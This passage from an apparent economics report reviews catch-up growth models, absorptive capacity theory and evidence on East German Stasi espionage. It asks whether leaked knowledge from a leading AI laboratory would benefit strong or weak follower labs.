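Under the exponential form, neither of the same two followers falls behind for ever. Without leaks, the strong one settles at 60 per cent of the frontier and the weak one at 29 per cent. Doubling c raises these levels to 75 and 44 per cent. Each gains about 15 percentage points, which is a much larger proportional gain for the weak follower.

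The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the choice of equation. To choose between the two, we need evidence from followers far behind the frontier, because the equations behave almost identically near it.

The example also treats g and c as independent, but in practice the same researchers supply both. Benhabib and Spiegel sketch a version of the exponential model in which a country must divide its educated people between imitation and innovation. It does best to put them all on imitation while it is far behind, then move them all to innovation once the gap is small enough. A real laboratory is unlikely to switch so abruptly, but a weak follower might do better than the table suggests by giving up on inventions of its own.

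### What 84 countries show

Benhabib and Spiegel used data from 84 countries to choose between the forms. They looked at growth from 1960 to 1995 in *total factor productivity*, which is output beyond what the quantities of labour and capital explain. They measured education by the average years of schooling of people over 25. In their equation, the number s sets the shape of the catch-up term. The form is logistic at s = 1 and exponential at s = −1, and there is a threshold whenever s is above zero.

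Their preferred estimate of s was 3.2, with a standard error of 1.9. That is far enough from −1 to make the pure exponential form unlikely. The evidence for a threshold is weaker, since they could rule out values of zero or below only at the 10 per cent level. When they replaced schooling in 1960 with average schooling over the period, the estimate fell to about 1.2, which is close to the logistic value but no longer significantly different from zero.

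On the preferred estimate, a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to match American productivity growth. Twenty-seven countries had less, and 22 of them fell further behind the United States over the next 35 years. The five exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria. Benhabib and Spiegel (2005) report the same count in the published version, a chapter of the *Handbook of Economic Growth*.

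This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Benhabib and Spiegel estimated the threshold from the same growth figures they then used to check it. They themselves say the check is "not a formal test".

The comparison group is a bigger problem. The draft compares the 22 out of 27 with the whole sample, in which it counts 49 of the 84 countries growing faster than the United States. But the country-by-country growth rates in the same draft show only 32 doing so, which means that 29 of the 56 followers above the threshold also fell behind. So 81 per cent of the countries below the threshold lost ground, against 52 per cent of those above it. That difference is still substantial. The model can also account for some of the losses above the threshold, because a country such as Switzerland, which started at over 90 per cent of the American level, could slip towards a lower long-run position without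 being in danger of falling ever further behind. But the 22 out of 27 is less impressive as a prediction when about three in five of all followers fell behind.

The exact figure of 1.78 years deserves little weight. Other versions of the equation put the threshold anywhere between 1.29 and 2.75 years. Benhabib and Spiegel's preferred version omits a constant term for growth unrelated to education, although the term was statistically significant when they included it. With it included, the estimated effect of schooling on innovation turned slightly negative, and the equation no longer yielded a threshold. They left it out on theoretical grounds, because they found it hard to imagine progress that is common to all countries and independent of education. The threshold is more stable in the versions based on average schooling, at 1.6 to 1.8 years with or without the constant.

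Low schooling also tends to come with other problems. Mozambique, where adults averaged about three months of school in 1960, had the worst productivity record in the sample, but it also had a long civil war. Benhabib and Spiegel tried to control for such differences by adding life expectancy, openness to trade, ethnic divisions and several geographic variables. The catch-up term remained robust, but the separate effect of schooling on innovation became much less certain.

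Duarte and Simões (2004), in *Human capital, mechanisms of technological diffusion and the role of technological shocks*, tried the same equation on seven Mediterranean countries, then added six from the European Union. They got very weak results, with estimates of s that matched neither form, including one of −12.5. They suggest that these countries may already have been above the threshold, in which case the data would provide little evidence about it. A sample of thirteen countries is too small to overturn a result from 84, but the study doesn't confirm that result either.

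Many countries built the missing capacity within a generation, a more hopeful sign for followers. Benhabib and Spiegel estimate that the threshold had risen to 1.95 years of schooling by 1995 as American schooling improved, yet only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

### Schooling, skills and machines

Average years of schooling is a crude measure of what Nelson and Phelps meant by h, the education of the people in a position to innovate. A national average mixes these people with everyone else, and counts a year in a bad school the same as a year in a good one. It would be almost useless for judging an AI laboratory's capacity to absorb technology, which may depend entirely on a few hundred researchers.

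Better measures of human capital do seem to help. Messinis and Ahmed (2010), in *Innovation, technology diffusion and poverty traps*, built an index of the cognitive skills that adults used in seventy countries between 1970 and 2003. When they put it into the Benhabib–Spiegel model alongside existing measures, it explained trends in technology growth best. The kind of education may matter too. Cerina and Manca, in *Catch me if you learn*, suggest that highly skilled people may be important even in countries at an early stage of development. Both findings bring the country evidence a little closer to the claim about AI, which concerns experts rather than the general population.

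A more serious challenge is that education may not be the main constraint. Parello and Venturini, in *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth* (2025), argue that the main constraint is capital, meaning the machines, buildings and equipment a country has per person. In their model, new knowledge is built into equipment, and people learn by investing in it. Adopting the leader's technology has an upfront cost, which takes a larger share of output the further behind the follower is in capital. Knowledge therefore flows only when the gap is moderate, because firms don't adopt if the gap is so wide that the cost exceeds the benefit, or so narrow that there is too little left to gain.

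In data from up to 179 economies between 1950 and 2019, countries with less capital per person than the United States tended to grow faster, as long as they had at least about a quarter of the American level. Below that, there was no significant effect.

Parello and Venturini also checked the Nelson–Phelps mechanism in a smaller set of about fifty countries on the near side of the capital threshold. If education governs the speed of catch-up, a shortfall in schooling should slow growth most in the countries furthest from the frontier, which have the most to copy. A wider schooling gap with the United States did go with slower growth, but no more so in countries further from the frontier. Schooling therefore seems to have mattered for some reason other than the one Nelson and Phelps gave. The result doesn't directly contradict the 1994 finding, which was clearest among the poorest countries,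 because this check leaves most of those out.

The nearest AI counterpart of machinery is compute. On that reading, the study supports the premise that a follower needs compute over the premise that it needs researchers. However, it would be wrong to rely on the study heavily, either in this report or in planning a laboratory.

 

Part of the apparent benefit of a capital gap may have nothing to do with knowledge, because standard growth theory predicts that an extra machine adds more to output where machines are scarce. When Parello and Venturini controlled for each country's income and productivity relative to the United States, the separate effect of capital disappeared for the countries above the quarter mark. They take this to mean that capital works by closing the income and productivity gaps, which is possible, but the regression can't show it.

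The dates also pose a problem. By their account, South Korea reached the quarter mark in the mid-1980s and China in the early 2010s, by which time both had been growing very fast for decades. In Benhabib and Spiegel's figures, South Korea's productivity grew by 4 per cent a year between 1960 and 1995, among the fastest rates in their sample. Most of those years came before it had the capital supposedly needed to absorb foreign knowledge.

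## Why imitation needs research of one's own

In the growth models, a country's catch-up rate depends on its schooling. For firms, Wesley Cohen of Carnegie Mellon and Daniel Levinthal of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a firm can use knowledge that spills over from others only if it already knows a good deal about the subject, and that it usually learns this by doing research itself. Economists had usually treated such knowledge as available to anyone.

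### Recognising, assimilating and applying

Cohen and Levinthal were writing about firms, so they used "applying" outside knowledge to mean putting it to commercial use. A firm's ability to recognise, assimilate and apply such knowledge depends on what they call prior related knowledge, which ranges from basic skills and a shared vocabulary to familiarity with the latest results in a field.

Someone at the firm has to *recognise* a useful idea among everything else the firm hears about its rivals. A rumour that a competitor trains models on their own reasoning means much more to someone who has tried something similar and knows why it failed than to someone who has never trained a model. Related expertise also helps a firm judge from early, partial advances whether a technology is likely to succeed.

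To *assimilate* an idea, people link it to concepts they already have. Cohen and Levinthal cite a comparison of students learning the programming language LISP. Students who already knew Pascal, another programming language, learned LISP much more effectively than those new to programming, partly because they better understood what programming concepts meant.

*Applying* an idea requires understanding why it works. In another study they cite, almost all students wrote new programs by analogy with examples, and their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked. Similarly, a follower with a rival's stolen code may be able to run it as it is, but to adapt the method to its own models, it has to know which parts matter and which only suit the rival's hardware.

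Brief exposure to a subject does not produce this kind of knowledge. The psychologist Harry Harlow, who worked largely with monkeys, concluded that little learning carries over from one type of problem to the next if practice on the first stops too early. By the same reasoning, an AI team that has only read about training methods will be worse at using a new one than a team that has run many experiments. Harlow's evidence concerns individual learners, however, and Cohen and Levinthal extend it to firms by analogy.

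They also argue that learning and inventing draw on nearly the same abilities. If so, the follower best able to use a leaked insight is also among the most likely to have discovered it on its own, so the leak can save it only a limited amount of work.

Besides doing research, firms gain absorptive capacity from manufacturing, which teaches them to spot better production methods, and from sending staff for advanced training.

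### What belongs to the organisation

A firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' capacities, because the person who hears of an idea is often not the one who can use it.

When outside knowledge is unfamiliar to most of the staff, a few people tend to follow it and translate it for their colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal call them *gatekeepers*. Even an excellent gatekeeper is of limited use if the others lack the background to understand the translation. Routing everything through one person is also risky in a field that is changing fast and unpredictably, since nobody knows in advance which team will need a given piece of news. In such a field, Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a broad range of staff to outside ideas.

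A laboratory that obtained a leak illegally may not dare to share it widely among its staff. If only three people may see a stolen document, the engineers who prepare the training data can't notice that it solves one of their problems. Norbert Wiener's wartime colleagues lost months because secrecy kept teams apart.

Colleagues also need a shared language of terms and symbols, but a group can become so used to its own way of thinking that it stops learning from outsiders. Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen studied 50 research project groups and found that groups communicated less with outsiders the longer their members had worked together. Managers call the resulting resistance to outside ideas the "not invented here" syndrome.

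The remedy is diversity of expertise. Employees' knowledge should overlap enough for them to understand one another, and differ enough that someone will recognise whatever new knowledge the company encounters. Japanese companies encouraged this by moving research staff into marketing and manufacturing, often for several years. It also helps if people know which colleagues to ask.

Much of this knowledge is specific to one firm, so Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could quickly buy absorptive capacity by hiring. For the same reason, the number of experienced researchers is an imperfect measure of an AI follower's strength. Two laboratories with a hundred researchers each may differ greatly in how quickly a useful idea reaches the person who needs it.

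### Lockout

Absorptive capacity accumulates, because what a firm learns this year makes it easier to learn more next year. A firm that learns less now will find it harder to learn later. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call *lockout*, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again be able to use new knowledge in that field, however valuable the knowledge becomes.

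They give two reasons why a firm that has left a field may not return. First, it can no longer judge what it is missing. It does not understand the significance of new results, so it keeps its old opinion of the field and sees no reason to go back. As they point out, a firm needs some absorptive capacity to appreciate the value of having it. Second, even if the firm realises that it has missed something important, learning everything it skipped may cost more than the opportunity is worth. Staying out can therefore be a reasonable decision at every step.

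Monsanto gave up making a type of silicon used in electronics. The political economist Robert Reich feared that the company could not reverse this decision, because each generation of the technology built on the last. Similarly, many makers of electromechanical calculators left the industry when calculators became electronic.

Through lockout, a follower's own choices might take it below the catch-up threshold of the growth models. But Cohen and Levinthal support the idea with examples and reasoning and don't test it. Their statistical model covers a single period, so it can't show what happens to a firm after it stops investing. And most countries that started below Benhabib and Spiegel's schooling threshold later passed it, so a weak start is not always permanent.

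In AI, the difficulty of returning is probably the more serious of the two obstacles. A company with no researchers can learn of an opportunity by seeing a rival release an impressive product, but it may still be unable to tell which of the many reported techniques made the product possible.

### The model

Cohen and Levinthal had put the theory into an equation in 1989. As Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates it, the new knowledge that firm i gains in a given period is

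z_i = M_i + γ_i(θ Σ M_j + T)

where:

- z_i is the addition to the firm's stock of knowledge;
- M_i is the firm's own investment in research;
- Σ M_j is the total research investment of all the other firms in the industry;
- θ is the share of that research that leaks out, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it);
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research;
- γ_i is the firm's absorptive capacity, the share of the available outside knowledge that it can use, also from 0 to 1.

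The parameter γ is the share of available outside knowledge that a firm can use, from 0, where it learns only from its own research, to 1, where it can use all of it. Unlike in older models, γ depends on M, the amount of research the firm does. More research raises γ, but each extra unit raises it by less than the one before.

Suppose rivals' research totals 100 units, T is 20, and γ = M/(M + 20). Under this formula, which is invented for illustration, a firm that does 20 units of research can use half of the available outside knowledge. That knowledge amounts to 0.2 × 100 + 20 = 40 units if θ is 0.2, and 60 units if θ doubles to 0.4.

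| Follower | Own research (M) | Absorptive capacity (γ) | New knowledge, θ = 0.2 | New knowledge, θ = 0.4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 0.5 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Middling | 5 | 0.2 | 13 | 17 | 4 |
| Very weak | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Doubling the leaks gives the strong follower ten more units of knowledge but the very weak one only 0.2, which is negligible if the leader is adding 60 units a year.

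The weakest follower still gains most in proportion, at 33 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the middling one and 25 per cent for the strong one. The same pattern holds as long as each extra unit of research raises γ by less than the last, because small research programmes then absorb more per unit of their own research than large ones do. The model therefore supports the smaller-gain reading of the argument about strong followers if we count units of knowledge, but contradicts it if we count percentages.

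The result would change if a team had to reach some minimum size before it could absorb anything. Suppose γ is zero for any firm that does less than 2 units of research. The very weak follower then gains nothing by either measure, so the no-gain reading is correct in its case. The result therefore depends heavily on how much the first few researchers can absorb, which the theory doesn't determine.

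### Why leaks can raise research spending

Economists had expected knowledge leaks to discourage research, because a firm has less reason to pay for discoveries that its rivals will copy. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, leaks also encourage research, because a firm gains the ability to understand other firms' knowledge by doing its own research, and that ability is more valuable when more knowledge leaks out.

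The strong follower in the table shows how. If it raises its own research from 20 units to 30, its γ rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With θ at 0.2, its new knowledge rises from 40 units to 54, so the ten extra units of research add 14 units of knowledge. With θ at 0.4, its new knowledge rises from 50 units to 66, a gain of 16, so the greater leakage makes its own research more productive.

Whether the firm spends more depends on which effect is larger. Cohen and Levinthal predict that the incentive to absorb knowledge is stronger when the knowledge is hard to learn and when a rival's progress does relatively little harm to the firm's profits. An AI follower well behind the leader has another reason not to worry about being copied, because the leader can learn little from it, although other followers might learn from it.

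Any estimate of a leak's benefit should account for the follower's own research spending. A follower that doubles its research budget after hearing of a breakthrough may advance quickly, but part of the advance comes from the larger budget.

Aghion and Jaravel, however, argue in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that more outside knowledge may give a follower no extra incentive to build absorptive capacity if its capacity is low enough. The follower would then neither use the knowledge nor prepare to use more. This can't happen in the numerical example above, where the first units of research raise γ fastest, but it could happen if a research team needed a minimum size. In that case, leaks would encourage the middling follower to invest, but not the weakest one.

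### Two objections to the equation

Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, object that γ depends only on the firm's own research and not on how much there is to absorb. Under the equation, a team of ten can use the same share of ten thousand leaked pages as it can of one.

In Kamien and Zang's model, the usable part of rivals' research is (1 − δ)x^δ X^(1−δ), where x is the firm's own research, X is its rivals' research, and δ measures how hard that research is to absorb, from 0 to 1. If the firm's own research stays fixed, doubling X raises the usable amount by 41 per cent when δ is 0.5, but by only about 7 per cent when δ is 0.9. When rivals' research is hard to absorb, a firm therefore gains little from having access to more of it unless it also expands its own research.

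Cohen and Levinthal assume that the harder knowledge is to learn, the more an extra unit of research adds to a firm's absorptive capacity. The other objection, made by Leahy and Neary, is that this can't continue indefinitely. A firm's own research doesn't help it absorb knowledge that anyone can absorb without effort or that nobody can absorb at all, so research helps most somewhere in between. A strong AI follower would therefore have its greatest advantage over a weak one with leaks that are difficult but intelligible, such as a terse description of a new training method. Its advantage would be smaller with a simple prompting trick, which both could use, or with a fragment of code too small for either to interpret.

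Dreyfus points out that the equation leaves out the cost of searching. A firm has to find leaked knowledge before it can absorb any, for instance by going to conferences, taking apart its rivals' products or talking to their customers. In his model, searching and research make each other more valuable, because a firm that doesn't search has no use for absorptive capacity, and a firm with little capacity gains little from searching.

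### The test on American manufacturers

Nobody can observe absorptive capacity directly, so Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory by looking at how much firms spend on research. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where there is more to learn and where learning is harder.

They used data on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms, in 151 lines of business. The Federal Trade Commission had collected the figures on research spending and sales for 1975 to 1977. A separate survey had asked research managers to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant eleven fields of science were to technical progress in their line of business.

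Cohen and Levinthal assumed that firms find it harder to learn from basic sciences, such as physics or chemistry, than from applied sciences, such as metallurgy, because basic scientists do not direct their work at firms' needs. They therefore expected research spending to rise more with the relevance of a basic science than with that of an applied one. For each extra point of relevance, research spending was higher by 0.189 per cent of sales for a basic science and lower by 0.080 per cent for an applied one. The difference between the two was statistically significant.

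Computer science was an exception. They had classed it as an applied science, but its relevance was associated with research spending about as strongly as the relevance of some basic sciences. They suggested that firms needed to do more research of their own to keep up with its rapid progress.

Other sources of knowledge fitted the same pattern. Research spending had the strongest association with knowledge from universities, followed by government laboratories, suppliers of materials, and suppliers of equipment. This was the predicted order, since an equipment supplier designs its products with the customer's problems in mind and a university usually doesn't. However, some differences between adjacent sources in this ranking were not statistically significant.

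Cohen and Levinthal also looked at leaks of knowledge between competitors, using managers' ratings of how well patents, secrecy, speed and other methods protected an innovation. Better protection encouraged research more in industries that relied on applied science than in those that relied on basic science. Their theory predicts this, because where learning is hard, leaks give firms a stronger incentive to do research so that they can absorb what rivals know, and this offsets the discouragement of having their own work leak. Four broad industries had enough data for separate analysis, and in two of them, chemicals and electrical equipment, research spending was higher where protection was weaker. Cohen and Levinthal caution that these separate results are not a direct test of their model, and the results narrowly missed statistical significance in one version of the analysis.

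The study shows that firms spent as they would if they were investing in learning, but it does not show that they learned or rule out simpler explanations. For example, firms may spend more where basic science is relevant because those industries offer more valuable things to discover, regardless of what firms absorb from others.

The study also compares industries with one another, since every firm in a line of business received the same scores for the relevance of science and the strength of protection. The claim about AI is that strong followers gain more from a leak than weak ones in the same industry, and the study does not compare strong and weak firms within an industry.

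Cohen and Levinthal's study also does not settle whether there is a minimum team size. About 24 per cent of the firms did no research in at least one of the years. Cohen and Levinthal thought some firms might need a certain capacity before the difficulty of learning affected their spending, so they ran the analysis both with and without the units that reported no research. The main results held either way, which makes them more credible but does not show whether a minimum exists.

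### Evidence from productivity

Productivity growth is a better measure of learning. Griffith, Redding and van Reenen (2004), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, followed industries in twelve countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. If research helps only with invention, it should raise productivity growth by the same amount in every industry, however advanced. If it also helps with imitation, it should raise growth more in industries further behind the frontier, because they have more to copy.

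"Mapping the Two Faces of R&D" found that research had economically and statistically significant effects on both catch-up and innovation. Education also played a major part, while trade had only a small effect. The paper concluded that studies using only American data may underestimate the return on research. Because the United States was often the leader, its industries had less to copy, so such studies could miss much of how research helps a follower catch up.

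This is more relevant to the claim about AI than the spending study is, because it links research with actual catch-up. But it covers whole industries in rich countries, where even the laggards had engineers, universities and established firms.

Studies of individual firms support the same conclusion. Leahy and Neary cite work by Magnus Blomström and Ari Kokko, who found that local firms learned most from foreign-owned ones when the technological gap between them was smallest. A simple advantage of backwardness would predict the opposite. Leahy and Neary find a study by Wakelin the most persuasive. Wakelin used one data set to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators, and another to show that other firms' research had more effect on the innovators' exports.

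But the absorptive capacity a firm needs may depend on the kind of spillover. Audretsch et al. report in *The role of firm capabilities and industry in the knowledge spillover* that firms need substantial capabilities of their own to absorb knowledge from other industries. In regions where much knowledge passes between firms in the same industry, however, a firm may become more innovative with very little research of its own. A small AI company surrounded by other AI companies could benefit in this way. The finding is evidence against the no-gain reading, though it doesn't show that a firm doing so little research could keep up with the frontier.

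### What imitation costs

If imitation takes research, it should also be expensive. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes what he calls the first empirical study of the question, published in 1981. He and his colleagues asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries about 48 new products, and compared what each product cost the innovator with what it cost to imitate legally.

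On average, imitation cost 65 per cent as much as innovation and took 70 per cent as long. For about half of the products, however, imitation cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent of what the innovator had paid.

For about one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation. In many of these cases, the innovator had better know-how from long experience with related products. Patents don't disclose this kind of knowledge, and rivals can't easily acquire it.

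Patents made less difference than we might expect. Rivals imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. The typical firm estimated that a patent had raised the cost of imitation by 11 per cent, though for prescription drugs the increase was about 30 per cent. For two of the unpatented products, lack of know-how was a bigger barrier to imitators than a patent would have been. Patenting them would have made imitation cheaper, because the innovator would have had to reveal information it was keeping secret.

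We should be careful about applying the 65 per cent to AI. It covers research but also factories, manufacturing and marketing, where a leak saves an imitator little, so the saving on research alone may have been much larger. Nobody had yet imitated 14 of the products, so those 14 figures were the innovator's estimates. Mansfield also drew his sample from major firms. If most of the imitators were major firms too, the figures show roughly what imitation costs a capable follower, and a weak one would probably have paid more or failed.

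### What research spending fails to measure

Most of this evidence uses research spending as a proxy for absorptive capacity because companies report it. But the same budget pays for inventing, learning from others and projects that fail. Research spending also doesn't measure gatekeepers, shared language or the mix of expertise, which Cohen and Levinthal thought essential, and it leaves out capacity that a firm gains through manufacturing or training.

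Later reviewers found that researchers had done little to fill these gaps. *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, published twenty years after the 1990 paper, found that the literature concentrated on the tangible results of absorptive capacity and had relatively little on how firms' organisation or individual employees produce it. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* counted over 10,000 publications that cited the concept, but said that, with very few exceptions, the actual routines involved "remain a black box".

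Judging absorptive capacity by results risks the same circular reasoning as inferring a country's social capability from the fact that it caught up. Measuring research spending beforehand avoids this, but spending is a poor measure of absorptive capacity. Griffith and her colleagues partly address the problem by testing whether research matters more for industries that are further behind.

In 2002, Shaker Zahra and Gerard George proposed splitting absorptive capacity in two. *Potential* absorptive capacity is the ability to acquire and assimilate outside knowledge. *Realised* absorptive capacity is the ability to transform that knowledge, by combining it with what the firm already knows, and to exploit it in products. An organisation can have a lot of potential capacity but little realised capacity. For example, an academic group might understand a leaked training method but have no means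 of training a large model with it.

The split between potential and realised capacity is useful for AI because it separates two premises of the argument about leaks. Researchers supply most of a laboratory's potential capacity, while compute largely determines how much of it the laboratory can realise. The split doesn't solve the measurement problem, because the obvious way to measure realised capacity is still to look at a firm's results, which brings back the circularity.

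### How hard AI research is to learn from

Cohen and Levinthal list several features that make knowledge harder or easier to absorb. AI research scores high on some and low on others.

AI is hard to learn because it advances quickly. The faster a field advances, the more people a firm needs to keep up with it, as Cohen and Levinthal's result for computer science suggested.

AI research is also highly *cumulative*, meaning that new findings build on earlier ones. To understand an improvement to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a newcomer has to understand that method first, and before that how language models work. But many recent advances build on the same few public foundations, such as the transformer. A new team therefore has a lot to learn at first, but once it has learned these foundations, it can make sense of a wide range of new ideas.

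Learning should be fairly easy by a third criterion. Knowledge is easier to absorb when it was developed for problems like the firm's own, and AI laboratories work on very similar problems. A rival's method for making training more efficient is much closer to what a follower needs than a new theorem from a mathematics department.

*Codification*, meaning how fully people have written the knowledge down, is harder to assess. AI methods end up as code, which a computer executes exactly, and no description of how to run a blast furnace was ever that complete. But code doesn't record why developers chose one setting over another or what went wrong when they tried the alternatives.

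Codifying knowledge, or putting it into a standard form that is easy to communicate, also takes effort. Bessen argues in *The Two Faces of Innovation* that this is worthwhile only once a technology is sufficiently developed. If that holds for AI, the newest methods, whose secrets are the most valuable if leaked, will tend to be the least well documented, even inside the laboratory that invented them.

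Published code makes older methods much easier to use. Cohen and Levinthal expected an innovation to spread faster when its makers had built it fully into equipment, because the buyer then needs less expertise. Similarly, a programmer can use a software library to train a small transformer without being able to derive the attention mechanism, so a follower needs little research of its own to use methods like this.

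Published code can help a weak follower prepare to use the leader's current secrets, even though it doesn't contain them. A small team can run published methods, change them and find out why the changes fail, without needing a leak or anyone's permission. In Cohen and Levinthal's account, absorptive capacity comes from this sort of practice.

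## What stolen knowledge has been worth

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, kept an electronic log of the scientific and technical information its informants sent from the West. Such full records of spying are rare, and this one survived the upheaval of 1989 by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to estimate how the stolen knowledge affected East German productivity. Unlike research budgets, the log shows what knowledge arrived and when. An earlier working paper of the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), explains the method at length and reports a smaller overall effect.

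Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc, so East Germany came to rely on spying to keep up. Most of its informants were salaried engineers and scientists, often of middle rank. One log lists 2,968 informants. The median informant sent four items, while one at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344.

State companies gave the Stasi lists of technology they wanted. In November 1986 Carl Zeiss Jena, which made optical and electronic equipment, asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered related technology and a sample in 1988. The company had a Stasi branch office on site. The people deciding what to steal already worked on the problem, so they could recognise useful knowledge, which is one part of absorptive capacity.

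The log contains 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, each with keywords describing its content. Glitz and Meyersson assigned the most common keywords to industries, which let them match 151,627 items to at least one of 16 sectors. About two thirds of the matched items concerned computers and electronics. Their analysis covers 1970 to 1989.

### The size of the gain

For each sector, Glitz and Meyersson estimated total factor productivity in both Germanies and took the gap between them in logarithms. In the 2017 version, the main equation is roughly:

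change in gap = ρ × (stolen items ÷ output) + η × (difference in patenting) − θ × (current gap) + sector effect + year effect

The change covers the next three years, and the stolen items are from the previous three. If espionage helps East Germany catch up, ρ is negative. Patent applications serve as a proxy for each country's own research because there are no consistent figures on research spending. The sector effects control for lasting differences between industries, and the year effects control for shocks common to all industries.

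A larger inflow of stolen information was associated with a narrowing productivity gap between East and West Germany. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) reports that, in the published version of the study, an increase of one standard deviation in this inflow narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage points.

This correlation may misstate the effect of spying for two reasons. A burst of innovation in a West German industry would widen the gap and give spies more to steal, so the correlation would understate the benefit of spying. The Stasi may also have concentrated on sectors that were about to catch up, or fall behind, for other reasons.

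Glitz and Meyersson therefore used two instrumental variables, which are sources of variation in the inflow that should be unrelated to a sector's prospects. One uses informants who were already active in 1970 and predicts each sector's later inflow from what they were supplying at the start. The other uses productive informants who stopped reporting, which Glitz and Meyersson think was often because they had retired or lost their jobs. In the 2017 working paper, ρ was −0.049 in the plain regression, −0.066 with the first instrument and −0.121 with the second. The differences were not statistically significant, so they kept −0.049, the smallest in magnitude. They also checked 18 other developed countries, which never received the stolen information, and found no significant sign that it had helped any of them.

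Without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been an estimated 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as a productivity gain of about 15 per cent from espionage, and values it at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

The exact figure calls for some caution because it grew from draft to draft. The June 2017 version implies a ratio only about 6 per cent lower, and ITIF's *Industrial Espionage Reduced Productivity Gap* (2020) cites 10.3 per cent from another version of the working paper. Even the smallest estimate implies that, without espionage, East Germany would have made almost no progress in closing the productivity gap with West Germany. In the 2017 data, West German productivity exceeded East German by 210 per cent in 1972 and 189 per cent in 1989. Without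 espionage, the 1989 figure works out at about 207 per cent.

Spying was also cheap. ITIF reports an estimated return of more than 500 to one on the cost of the spying. That estimate leaves out the cost of absorption, which is the wages of the scientists and engineers who turned documents into products.

Most of the gain came from relatively few items. The Stasi's evaluators had graded about 40 per cent of the material in the 2017 data, and they rated only 2.8 per cent of those items "very valuable". These top-rated items had by far the largest effect on productivity. The pattern among the lower grades makes less sense, because items in the second-best grade had no detectable effect while items graded as low in value seemed to help. Either the evaluators could recognise only the most obviously valuable items, or the estimates for the other grades are too noisy to trust.

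### Why closer sectors gained more

The returns were largest in sectors closest to the West German frontier. The 2017 paper found this by sorting the data into four equal groups by the size of the productivity gap at the start of each period and estimating the effect of stolen information separately for each group. The table converts the estimates from logarithms.

| East Germany's distance behind | Fall in the West-to-East productivity ratio for each extra stolen item per million euros of output |
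|---|---|
| Smallest gap | 32% |
| Second quarter | 12% |
| Third quarter | 6% |
| Largest gap | 3% (not distinguishable from zero) |

Relative to output, an item was worth about ten times as much in the closest sectors as in the most distant ones. This supports the version of the argument about strong followers in which distant followers gain less. It doesn't establish that they gain nothing, because the estimate for the most distant quarter of sectors is too imprecise to distinguish no effect from an effect as large as the average.

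Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers in sectors closer to West German productivity were better able to use what they received, and conclude that absorptive capacity was a prerequisite for success. But they measured productivity rather than absorptive capacity, so a factory with excellent engineers and unreliable steel deliveries would appear far behind. The estimated size of the gap also depends on how one converts East German prices and on assumptions about capital. This has little effect on the main result, which concerns changes in the gap, but it could put a sector in the wrong quartile. By these estimates, East German food and tobacco, petroleum and utilities at times matched or beat their West German counterparts. Some of the largest apparent returns to stealing Western knowledge may therefore come from industries that had little catching up to do.

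A more direct test would be to check whether stolen items were worth more in sectors that already had more researchers. The authors had figures on graduates in research only from 1986 onwards, and they used patents to control for research rather than for this test.

Griffith and colleagues had found the opposite pattern for ordinary research, which raised productivity more in industries further from the frontier. Both results could be right, because an industry far behind may gain a lot from building its own capacity but little from more information until it has done so.

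East Germany also had many skilled people. Hünermund and Hipp (2024), in *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, report that by 1990 it employed a larger share of research staff than West Germany and had a better-educated population on average. Even its most backward industries could call on trained scientists, so we can't learn much from its case about a follower that has none. Having scientists wasn't always enough, either. The Soviet Union had many, but its stolen technology often led to dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

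### What theft did to East German research

Espionage also crowded out East Germany's own research. In the 2017 estimates, a one standard deviation larger inflow of stolen knowledge was associated with 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros of output over the next three years, a drop equal to about half the East German average. West German patenting did not change. Some of the East German decline was a deliberate saving, since the Stasi estimated that its spying had saved the economy about 75 million marks in research spending.

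The historian Kristie Macrakis considered the whole programme a failure, partly because the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson agree that espionage damaged research, but not that the programme failed overall. In their 2017 simulation, the estimated benefit of espionage falls by only about a quarter after accounting for the extra research East Germany would have done without spies.

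If Cohen and Levinthal are right, a follower that replaces research with theft should gradually lose the ability to use what it steals. The drop in patents is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because engineers who take apart and rebuild a Western computer still get practice, even though they produce nothing new enough to patent.

Hünermund and Hipp's study of East German inventors suggests that stealing Western knowledge had some value. They traced the careers of 25,218 people who were inventing in East Germany in 1989 and 1990, just before most of their employers closed or changed hands. Those in fields that had received more stolen knowledge were more likely to join a new organisation and keep inventing in reunified Germany. This makes it unlikely that copying had ruined their skills.

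### Electronics

West German productivity in computers and electronics was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972, according to the 2017 paper, and 5.2 times by 1989, despite an enormous inflow of stolen information to East Germany. In the paper's simulation, the 1989 gap would have been 6.6 times without espionage.

In the simulation, the leaks made East German electronics about 28 per cent more productive than it would otherwise have been, a much bigger gain than the economy as a whole made. ITIF cites 41 per cent from another version of the working paper. Either figure counts against the view that stolen knowledge brought no gain, and fits the view that it helped but left East Germany behind, since electronics lost ground despite the leaks.

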